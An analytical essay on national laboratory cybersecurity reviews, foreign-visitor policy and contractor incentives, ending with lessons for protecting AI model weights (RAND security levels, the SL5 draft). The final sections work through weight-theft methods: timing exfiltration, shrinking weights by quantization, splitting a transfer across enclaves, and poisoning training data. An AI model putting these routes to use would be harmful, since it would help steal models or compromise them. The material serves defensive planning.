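ESnet's operators could be well placed to notice that several laboratories were sending data to the same unfamiliar server. They would also have records that an intruder inside a laboratory could not delete. But they could not see the intruder moving between office computers, and they usually could not read encrypted data. A stolen gigabyte would be hard to spot among scientific transfers thousands of times larger. The shared sensors outside the laboratories' firewalls were already doing some of this monitoring by 2012, although participation was optional.

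The department has since provided some of what Jefferson's staff asked about. iJC3 now operates around the clock, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of the Chief Information Officer*. When a site can't handle a serious event on its own, the 2024 order requires iJC3 to give it access to incident responders. Sites can also send iJC3 suspicious programs, which it runs automatically in an isolated system to observe what they do.

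iJC3 also manages a protective DNS service for the department. DNS is the system that computers use to look up the internet address behind a name, and the protective version refuses to look up names on a list of hostile ones. If one laboratory finds that its malware contacts a particular domain, iJC3 can block that name for all of them at once. Malware with a numerical address built into it doesn't need a lookup, so this service can't stop it.

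iJC3's published list of main services includes neither traffic monitoring by ESnet nor a dedicated forensic link. A laboratory that may have to disconnect should therefore arrange a separate connection for sending evidence, and test it before a breach.

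## What review commissions said about openness, foreign visitors and contractors

Auditors have found the same kinds of weaknesses at the laboratories for decades, and several commissions have tried to explain why. Two gave nearly opposite answers. In 1999 a presidential panel blamed the laboratories' culture and the department's confused management, and called for a new agency to run the weapons laboratories. In 2002 another commission blamed badly designed rules from headquarters, and wanted the laboratories' directors and scientists to take more responsibility for security.

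### The 1999 presidential panel

In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Officials feared that China had obtained secrets about US warheads. A four-member panel led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* that June. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed over 700 documents and visited five sites.

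The panel thought foreign intelligence services were particularly interested in the laboratories' supercomputing research, because under a test ban computer simulation was the best way to check that a new weapon would work. But the department had been slow to protect its computers. In 1986 its inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could move classified files to the open part of a system undetected. In April 1999 the Secretary of Energy, Bill Richardson, confirmed that someone had transferred classified weapons codes at Los Alamos to an unclassified system. He ordered the weapons laboratories to shut down their computers for weeks, yet in June an employee could still copy secrets to a tape and walk out with it. In 2006 a subcontractor's worker took secrets out on a flash drive.

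The panel blamed a culture in which many scientists and managers saw security as a nuisance. For example, when one laboratory had to start monitoring its outgoing email for secrets, its staff checked the messages but not the attachments.

Responsibility was also very unclear. Until 1999, Sandia answered to nine security organisations within the department. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends." The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary. Clinton ordered changes to counterintelligence in February 1998, and the department took almost 13 months to send the laboratories a plan for carrying them out.

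The panel compared the department with the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs US spy satellites. The agency managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contracting officers, while the department's Albuquerque office alone had about 1,300 staff to oversee Sandia, Los Alamos and several other contractors. The agency's security officials also had a vote in every management decision. The panel acknowledged that building satellites and designing weapons are different kinds of work.

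The panel proposed that Congress create either a semi-autonomous agency within the department or a wholly independent one like NASA. In either case, the agency's director would serve at least five years, its security and counterintelligence chiefs would report directly to the director, and the weapons laboratories would have no further ties to the department's field offices.

### The founding of NNSA

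The Senate first voted for an "Agency for Nuclear Stewardship", the name the panel had proposed. Congress then settled on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in a defense bill that Clinton signed on 5 October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy*. Clinton signed it reluctantly. The Federalist Society's *Clinton to Nullify Provisions of National Security Law* (1999) quotes his objection to provisions meant to isolate NNSA's staff and contractors from outside direction. NNSA was due to start work on 1 March 2000 under the Department of Energy's implementation plan.

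The reform was meant to end confusion about who was responsible, but the new boundary inside the department left it with two counterintelligence offices. The resulting confusion seems to have contributed to the long delay in telling the Secretary about NNSA's stolen personnel file.

The head of NNSA, who had known about the theft, could have kept quiet about it under the panel's design too. That weakens one possible defense of the panel, that nobody had tried the full separation it wanted.

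### The 2002 commission

In May 2000, two hard drives with classified weapons data went missing at Los Alamos. They turned up more than a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice. That October, Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, to lead a 19-member study of science and security at all the department's laboratories. Hamre's Commission on Science and Security reported in May 2002.

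By then the department had responded to the Los Alamos cases with new rules. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre argued that many of these were "simply misguided or misapplied". The rules applied to laboratories that did no classified work as well as to the weapons laboratories, and staff saw them as arbitrary. Scientists concluded that security officials cared more about compliance than about secrets, while security officials concluded that scientists could not be trusted without detailed rules. Hamre thought this loss of trust was dangerous because scientists are the first people who can protect a secret.

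He compared the department's secrets to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified research. He argued that the department should protect the islands well instead of spreading its effort over the whole ocean. For example, if a department with secrets in ten of its 1,000 buildings divided an extra $1 million for security equally, each building would get $1,000, perhaps enough for a better lock. If it spent the money only on the ten, each would get $100,000.

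The commission also wanted the department to account for the research lost to security measures. If a new login procedure takes each of 10,000 scientists ten minutes of an eight-hour day, the lost time is equivalent to about 208 full-time scientists. That loss might be justified to protect weapons codes but far too large to protect physics data that is due for publication. The commission found that the department had no system for making such comparisons.

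The commission's main proposal was to make each laboratory's director both chief scientist and chief security officer, with full control of the security budget and strict accountability for the results. Headquarters would set standards and check performance but leave the methods to each laboratory. It also recommended a single head of counterintelligence for the department.

Vague categories made the rules harder to follow. The commission found no usable definition of "sensitive unclassified information", and laboratories had invented their own labels for it. A scientist who can't tell whether a file is sensitive may restrict harmless data or release data that needs protection.

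The department said it had begun carrying out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics. Completing them would be harder, as the 1999 panel had found with earlier reforms.

### Where the two reports agree, and a weakness in the islands

Both reports favoured keeping contractors in charge of the laboratories, making managers answerable for security and continuing to work with foreign scientists. Both also thought the department gave computer security too little attention. They disagreed mainly about who should decide a laboratory's security measures. The 1999 panel wanted a powerful security chief to make policy for all the weapons laboratories, while Hamre's commission wanted each director to design a security program suited to the laboratory's work.

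Hamre's case is convincing on physical security and paperwork. It is less convincing on networks, where an intruder can use a machine that stores nothing valuable to reach one that does, as happened with Pacific Northwest's public web servers in 2011. A risk-based system therefore has to rate each machine by what an intruder could reach from it as well as by what it stores.

A later National Academies study of NNSA and its laboratories came closer to Hamre's view. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, staff and managers felt that NNSA was micromanaging them, and in one case NNSA headquarters had tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement about how to do a technical task. The committee recommended fewer reports and less administrative work for the laboratories' leaders.

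It also concluded that safety and security systems had improved enough that they no longer needed special attention. That conclusion is hard to accept for computer networks, because GAO still found gaps in monitoring in 2022.

### The evidence behind the reports

These reviews are good evidence about how the department was organised. Interviews can show that officials can't name their boss, or that a president's order took a year to reach the laboratories, even if no espionage is proven. The reviews are also useful evidence about morale, though people who agree to speak to a commission may be unusually unhappy with the system or keen to defend it.

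The 1999 panel believed that the laboratories had lost some nuclear secrets, but wrote that in most cases of suspected theft the record supported "plausible inferences—but not irrefutable proof". Key information about the W-88, the warhead at the centre of the main investigation, had been available to many government and military organisations since at least 1983, so a leak could have come from any of them.

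The panel was less careful when it called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", in which NASA and the Pentagon's research agency had combined good science with respectable security. A controlled experiment would compare agencies that differed only in their management, but these agencies had different secrets and probably different enemies. NASA's example also looks weaker in hindsight, because the stolen files that Shawn Carpenter found in 2004 included documents about one of its spacecraft.

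Hamre's commission, by contrast, described scientists' frustration in detail, but its summary does not estimate how many hours or discoveries scientists had lost because of the rules, or how many leaks the rules had prevented. Neither report is therefore enough to determine whether a particular rule was worthwhile.

The department could test a rule by introducing it at half the laboratories a year before the others and comparing how many planted fake emails or unauthorised laptops got through in each group. It would learn more from planted attempts than from real breaches, which are too rare and too often undetected. It could also measure how much the rule slowed research by asking staff to log the hours they lost.

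### Open science and outside users

An open-science laboratory has to be open to outsiders, because many of its users work elsewhere and have to publish their results. Hamre argued that the weapons laboratories need this openness too, because classified work increasingly depends on ideas from unclassified science.

He wanted the president to reissue a 1985 directive that generally exempts fundamental research from security controls. Officials who want to restrict such research must use a formal process, such as classifying it. This prevents local managers from creating their own restrictions out of caution, but it also means someone has to notice in time when a line of open research has become dangerous.

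An open laboratory that publishes its research still needs to protect its network, which also holds unpublished work. In 1999 the presidential panel heard that foreign nationals living outside one weapons laboratory could dial in to its unclassified networks, and that the laboratory did not monitor what they did. The laboratory could have monitored them without stopping the collaboration.

### Foreign visitors

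The number of foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories roughly doubled in the decade before the 1999 report. The increase was fastest among visitors from countries the department labels "sensitive", meaning that their intelligence services pose a threat.

| Period | Foreign visitors a year | From sensitive countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 3,800 | 500 | 13% |
| Mid-1990s | 5,900 | Over 1,600 | 27% |
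| 1998 | 7,600 | About 2,600 | 34% |

The 1998 figures come from the department and the earlier ones from GAO, so the counts may not be exactly comparable. Checks weakened over the same period. In 1988 every visitor from a communist country needed a records check, but by 1996 visitors from sensitive countries needed one only if they entered a secure area or discussed a sensitive subject. In 1994 the department also let Los Alamos and Sandia skip background checks on some visitors to save money and reduce a backlog.

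Even so, Rudman's panel wanted foreign visits to continue. It praised an Oak Ridge supercomputing team of three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian that had won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in the field. It advised laboratory staff to be courteous to visitors but to assume they might be collecting information for their governments. An employee who wanted to invite someone from a sensitive country would have to justify the visit.

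In March 2008 the department's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, reported on how well the sites were managing these visits, according to Lobsenz in Defense Daily. At one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign nationals he checked still had access to the site but no longer needed it. At least one visitor used his badge to enter a laboratory twice after hours in the month after his assignment ended. His background check had expired four months before, and nobody could explain what he was doing there.

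One weapons laboratory let researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops, provided the laptops stayed off its network. Its counterintelligence staff worried that a visitor could connect one anyway, then copy data, look for weaknesses or plant malware. Friedman did not report that anyone had done so, but he recommended restricting connections from all computers that the government did not own.

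That recommendation has the advantage of applying regardless of nationality. US citizens could also bring in laptops under the same policy, and an infected laptop is just as dangerous whoever carries it. A laboratory can require every computer to present a digital certificate before it connects to the network, and issue certificates only to computers its own staff manage. Visitors can use a separate guest network that connects only to the internet. There was an equally simple remedy for the visitor's expired background check, which was a badge that stopped working on the last day of his assignment.

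Departing employees cause the same problem. Friedman also checked 199 people at the department's headquarters who were cleared for especially sensitive intelligence and found that 17 had left or changed jobs, including one who had been gone for about six years.

### Contractors and their fees

A contractor secures the laboratory's network from day to day, and the department is supposed to check that it does. Each side can blame the other, and before 1999 the department had few penalties stronger than a complaint but milder than ending the contract. The 1999 panel recommended withholding performance fees from contractors that failed to meet security standards, as the satellite agency could already do. It also wanted contracts to specify the standards and let the contractor decide how to meet them. Hamre's commission agreed that contracts should be written this way.

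That approach depends on having current standards and somebody who can test them. A 2026 audit still found some of the department's contracts out of date. Having many overseers does not guarantee the right expertise. The panel had complained that the Albuquerque office was too large, but in 2006 NNSA's Los Alamos office had too few people to inspect the contractor's computer systems.

Fees give the department some leverage over contractors, as NNSA showed when it cut the University of California's fee after the 2004 disk scare. But the threat of a cut can also give a contractor a reason to hide a breach. Suppose a contractor loses $5 million whether it reports a breach or the department discovers it, and an unreported breach has a 30% chance of being discovered. Hiding the breach would then cost the contractor $1.5 million on average, which is less than it would lose by reporting it.

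The department could correct this by raising the penalty for a concealed breach above about $16.7 million ($5 million ÷ 0.3), but that is nearly twice the largest fee the university could have earned that year. Reducing the penalty for a promptly reported breach to less than $1.5 million is more practical. A contractor would also worry about its reputation and about losing the contract, which could lead it either to report a breach or to conceal it.

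### The dispute over foreign nationals in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals in Congress go much further than either commission did. In January 2026, eleven senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from working at the laboratories. The Energy Department had approved about 3,200 Chinese citizens in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, a government program to speed up AI development.

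Two of them, Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, wrote again in June. EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* reproduces their letter, which gives the department's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025.

| Type of access | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short visits | 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment | 2,100 |
| Use of research facilities, on site or remotely | Over 5,000 |

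The last row counts occasions of access, so one researcher could appear many times. The other groups may also overlap, and adding up the column would overstate the number of people. None of the figures is a count of thefts.

The senators mainly argue that China could coerce even an honest scientist into spying after the scientist had passed every check, because Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services on demand. This is a reasonable objection to relying on vetting alone, since a background check covers only a person's past. But the legal duty is weak evidence of how often Chinese officials make such demands of visiting scientists, or how often the scientists comply.

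Lee and Cotton introduced a bill on the subject, the GATE Act, in March 2025, and said Democrats were blocking it in committee. In August 2026 lawmakers proposed to bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of a Washington Free Beacon report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. Only the Energy Secretary could allow an exception, with counterintelligence officials' agreement and 30 days' notice, according to Zakharova's *США могут запретить гражданам РФ и КНР доступ к нацлабораториям* (2026).

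Meanwhile, the department was reducing its rules. That month it revised a set of operating directives after working with the laboratories' leaders, and Wright said removing unnecessary barriers would give scientists more freedom. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) promises to maintain "rigorous safety and security standards" but does not specify which security rules changed.

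Scientists argued for admitting foreign colleagues long before these bills. By 1995, people who were not US citizens earned 40% of the science and engineering doctorates awarded by American universities, up from 27% in 1985. In 2002 Hamre warned that the country could not train enough scientists of its own and needed to avoid driving others away from unclassified work. A ban could also lead a talented researcher to join a competing laboratory in China.

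The choice between vetting and a ban depends on how many visitors are spies and how accurately vetting identifies them, and nobody has published either number. Suppose that one in 500 of the 3,200 people approved in 2024, or about six, was collecting information for a government. Vetting that caught 80% of spies and wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else would stop about five of the six and turn away 160 innocent researchers, while a ban would stop all six and turn away nearly 3,200. A ban might still be justified at a weapons laboratory, where one spy could do enormous damage, but it would be much harder to defend at a laboratory that publishes almost everything.

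A ban would also have done little to prevent the laboratories' known network breaches, since in no public account of them did the intruders need a foreign visitor to let them in. An intruder using a stolen login also avoids any nationality check that the login's owner has already passed.

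## What the laboratories' experience offers AI developers

National laboratories now run AI companies' models on their supercomputers, and some security specialists want those companies to protect their models the way governments protect secrets. The laboratories and the companies have a similar layout, and both can expect interest from foreign intelligence services. But a company's most valuable file is far larger than the documents intruders took from the laboratories, and customers use it over the internet all day.

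### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI, on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) requires the Energy Secretary to build a single platform from the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, government datasets and AI models. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It produced 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

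The order requires the platform to meet federal cybersecurity standards and the rules on classified information and supply chains. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must follow "uniform and stringent" access rules, and the Secretary must establish "the highest standards of vetting" for users.

The order gave the Secretary 90 days to list the available computers, 120 to plan how to bring in outside data, and 270 (until 21 August 2026) to try to demonstrate a working platform. It set no deadline for the vetting procedures or the partners' cybersecurity standards, and it did not list security among the topics for the Secretary's annual report. The department may have done this work anyway, but outsiders have no deadline or published document to check it against.

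FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the program's consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November, and that companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Each partner connected to the platform is another possible way in for attackers, as suppliers were in several of the breaches since 2020.

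At Oak Ridge, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer. AlphaEvolve generates variations of existing code, which the researchers test for speed and energy use. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said that work that could have taken months or years took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Experts have to review the code before anyone uses it in scientific applications. They presumably look mainly for mistakes, and might miss a flaw that an intruder at the supplier had hidden in the code.

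### OpenAI's model on a classified machine

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Researchers had used Venado in its first year for work such as materials science and disease treatment. The laboratory then moved it to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories share it to study subjects such as the aging of plutonium. Thom Mason, the director who oversaw this, had run Oak Ridge during its breaches in 2007 and 2011. Los Alamos planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026.

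A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. To run o3 behind an air gap, Los Alamos must have had a copy of the weights there. OpenAI kept its own copies to serve customers, so a thief who wanted o3 did not need to attack the laboratory. Venado's isolation therefore mostly protects what researchers type into the model and what they get back.

### The Inspector General's warning

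In December 2025, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* advised that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for AI. MeriTalk reported this as a finding that the department "lacks an enterprise-wide framework". That is a reasonable reading, but the department already had a 2025 AI strategy and was writing a compliance plan that would cover security and risk management.

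The same report gives reasons why a department-wide rule on AI might be hard to enforce. Some sites followed the cybersecurity instructions of their local federal overseers but not those of the department's chief information officer. Others resisted his office's efforts as "unfunded mandates". The department had also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees during 2025.

An AI company should find it easier than the laboratories did to make the same security change across every team. Its teams usually have the same management and employer, so its security chief can order them all to make the change, provided that senior managers support the order when it delays a product.

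### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by a US research organisation, is the best-known plan for protecting AI models. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed government security staff, AI companies' employees and other specialists. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

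| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
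| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight independent layers |

SL5 is the level closest to a weapons laboratory's classified network. RAND considered it impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, is now trying to make it possible. In March it published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though contributing did not mean endorsing the result.

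The draft borrows heavily from government practice:

- Buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals.
- Staff belong to one of five sensitivity tiers, an imitation of security clearances. Entering a protected area unescorted requires the highest tier, and nobody may be there alone.
- The network for developing models has no outside connections. Sites can be joined by encrypted links, much as classified machines at Livermore and Los Alamos are.
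- Inside that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", which run only code that staff have tested and signed.

The controls come from a NIST catalogue that the agency adapted for supercomputers in May 2026, so a company and a laboratory could compare their measures item by item.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies must start now because secure buildings and chips take years to design. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This is the strongest part of their case, because a company that is unsure whether it will need SL5 can still reserve a suitable building, but it can't add one quickly after a theft.

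### Objections to copying the laboratories

Intruders broke into the laboratories' unclassified networks, but SL5 copies the classified ones. No public account describes an outsider reaching a laboratory's classified network over the internet. This is only moderate evidence that air gaps work, because the government would probably keep such a breach secret. Air gaps also did not stop a worker with a clearance from taking classified files home from Los Alamos on a flash drive.

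RAND's experts disagreed about how much the higher security levels would achieve. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a company could pay for SL5 and still have its model stolen, though SL5 might make the theft slower and more expensive.

Isolation also slows work, so Jefferson's accelerator staff gave up their plan to keep their machines permanently off the internet. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would reduce productivity. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to a model's weights, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

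Security measures that slow work do more harm to a company with competitors than to a weapons laboratory, which does not lose customers if a calculation takes an extra month. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delays by keeping most research outside the enclaves that hold model weights. They admit that their rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because any transfer above the enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier who carries a terabyte a day moves as much data as a 93-megabit-per-second link, but machines in ordinary distributed training exchange updates far more often than once a day.

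Private companies may also be unable to vet staff well enough. They can interview references and monitor access, but they lack a government's investigative powers and files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the government would have to help with vetting. If it did, companies would probably face the dispute over foreign researchers that has divided the laboratories' overseers since the 1990s.

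The most serious objection is that a company has to serve its model over the internet. RAND exempted models in production from the completely isolated network and called for more research into protecting them. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by focusing on models that a company uses internally, especially to automate its own AI research. A company that wants to sell access to its best model would therefore need a different design for that model or have to accept a lower security level.

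An AI service for outside customers is more like an open-science supercomputer than a classified one. Outside users can run their own programs on an open-science machine, whereas an AI company's customers usually just send and receive text, so a stolen customer account lets an intruder do much less. But a competitor can train an imitation of a model on its answers, while supercomputer managers have no similar worry about ordinary use.

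### Logins, inventories and disconnection

The laboratories' most useful lesson for a company is to separate the identity system for its training cluster from the one for its offices. At Jefferson and Pacific Northwest, intruders gained control of the Windows logins, and that control can defeat internal firewalls. A company can easily recreate the problem, because RAND's measures for SL1 include single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for everything. Single sign-on is sensible for email and expenses, but access to the weights needs separate accounts and administrators.

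Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting past each of SL4's four layers. If the layers are independent, his chance of getting past all four is 1 in 625 (0.2⁴). If all four accept logins from the same server, he may need to break into only that server, and his chance could still be 20%.

Separate logins are becoming more important as phishing improves. According to FedTech, Robert Roser of Idaho National Laboratory warned in 2026 that intruders can use AI to write realistic emails and compromise identities quickly. A training cluster also has many automated programs with their own logins, and a growing number of AI agents. An agent that uses a researcher's login can do anything the researcher can, so it should have its own account with fewer permissions.

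Idaho's 2020 breach showed the need for an inventory of servers exposed to the internet. An AI company also needs a list of every copy of its model weights, since a thief will choose the worst-protected one. Some copies are still on researchers' laptops, according to the talk *Security*. Training creates more copies, because the system regularly saves its progress in case a machine fails. A run that saves every six hours for 60 days leaves 240 copies, the later ones nearly complete, unless staff delete the older ones. Los Alamos made its disks easier to track by destroying most of them, and a company can similarly delete old saves.

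Disconnecting a training cluster from outside networks may be easier than disconnecting an office. A training job that already has its data mostly uses the cluster's internal network, so it could continue while staff investigate. A job spread over several sites would stop, and so might one that needs an outside server to check licences or store its results. If a cluster cost $1 million a day (an illustrative figure), leaving it idle for the 16 days that Oak Ridge spent offline would waste $16 million. A company can test whether a job would keep running by cutting the outside connection for an hour during a real one. Managers who know the job will continue are more likely to approve a disconnection in time.

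The machines that serve customers are harder to disconnect because the company loses revenue immediately. They should be separate from the training cluster and have their own connection, so that staff can isolate either one, as Oak Ridge's staff did with their accelerator.

AI companies can adopt independent email, which served Jefferson well in 2011, with almost no changes. They may also need a separate chat service and a copy of their emergency instructions outside the main login system. Otherwise, an intruder using an employee's account could read the company's plans for removing intruders.

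### How long a theft takes

SL5 also relies on a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclave, a measure that none of the public accounts of the laboratories' breaches describes. The time to send a file is its size in bits (eight times its size in bytes) divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. The table assumes that the thief can use the whole connection.

| What the thief sends | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
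|---|---|---|
| Five-kilobyte note on a training method | Less than a millisecond | 0.04 seconds |
| One gigabyte of documents | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 250-gigabyte compressed copy of the weights | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| One-terabyte weights file | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

An intruder could take the weights in one evening at the faster speed, but at the slower one he would need about three months, and the defenders would have that long to notice him. Oak Ridge's staff detected their intruders after four days, when a 1-megabit connection could have carried at most 43 gigabytes, or 4% of the weights. Jefferson's staff took 37 days, in which the same connection could have carried about 40%.

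Many models still work fairly well if each weight is stored less precisely, so an intruder who can run programs in the enclave may be able to shrink the file to a quarter of its size before sending it. This smaller copy, shown in the third row, would leave in 23 days, two weeks before a company as slow as Jefferson would notice. A company should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. The limit should also cover all the company's connections combined, because a thief with access to five enclaves could send a fifth of the file from each and finish sending the original terabyte in under 19 days.

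The limit on how fast data can be sent should be built into hardware. An intruder with an administrator's login could raise a limit set in software, but somebody would have to visit the building to replace a device that physically can't send any faster.

### Whether a slow connection is enough for real work

RAND's experts had a heated debate about limiting output. Some thought it would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought it would hinder legitimate use without preventing theft. The answer probably depends on how many people use the model.

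At about six bytes a word, a 1-megabit connection carries roughly 20,000 words a second. That is enough for 1,000 researchers to receive 20 words a second each, which is faster than most people read. To serve a million customers at the same rate, the company would need 960 megabits a second, enough to carry the one-terabyte file out in 2.3 hours.

A thief who used the whole connection would interrupt the service, and staff would notice. But if he used only 1% of it, he would finish in less than ten days, and staff might mistake his traffic for a busy week. A limit on total output is therefore fairly weak protection for a public service. The company would also have to check that the outgoing data looks like answers to customers and that its volume matches the number of questions.

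Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep the limit low for internal use, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave.

An open-science laboratory often cannot meet that condition. Its outside users may need to download terabytes of results, so a slow connection would stop their research as well as theft. A company has much less reason to send its model weights anywhere, so it can use a slow connection to protect them.

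### Which defense suits which asset

Limits on outbound data would have done little to protect most of what intruders took from the laboratories. Oak Ridge lost at most about a gigabyte in 2011, which would take a little over two hours to send at 1 megabit a second. AI companies have small secrets too, such as techniques and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these could leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It lists 44 ways to attack such knowledge and proposes five more security levels for it.

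| Asset | Effect of a slow outbound connection | Defenses that suit it better |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used only inside the company | Strong, if staff can detect an intruder within weeks | Few copies, an isolated network, sealed ports |
| Weights that serve the public | Weak | A narrow interface, checks on what leaves |
| Research methods and source code | Almost none | Fewer people with access, vetting, monitoring of who reads what |
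| Personnel and customer records | Small | Deleting old records, separate access for each database |
| A model's reliability | None | Signed code, checks on incoming data, protected backups |

Even for weights, the slow connection protects only against theft over the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so an employee could still carry out the whole model. Sealed ports and a rule that nobody works alone would guard against that better than any network device.

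Research methods are the hardest to protect, because the people who improve a model have to know how it works. A company could put all its researchers behind an air gap, but they would still remember what they had read when they went home or took a job with a competitor. It can divide the knowledge so that each team learns only what it needs, although this somewhat limits the exchange of ideas. In 2002, John Hamre's commission raised the same concern about security rules at the laboratories.

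The last row concerns sabotage, where the danger comes from incoming data. An intruder could plant misleading examples in a model's training data, and a company that trains on public web pages can't avoid taking in text from strangers. Thiergart and colleagues want new data to wait in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they concede that the best available checks still fail against sophisticated attackers.
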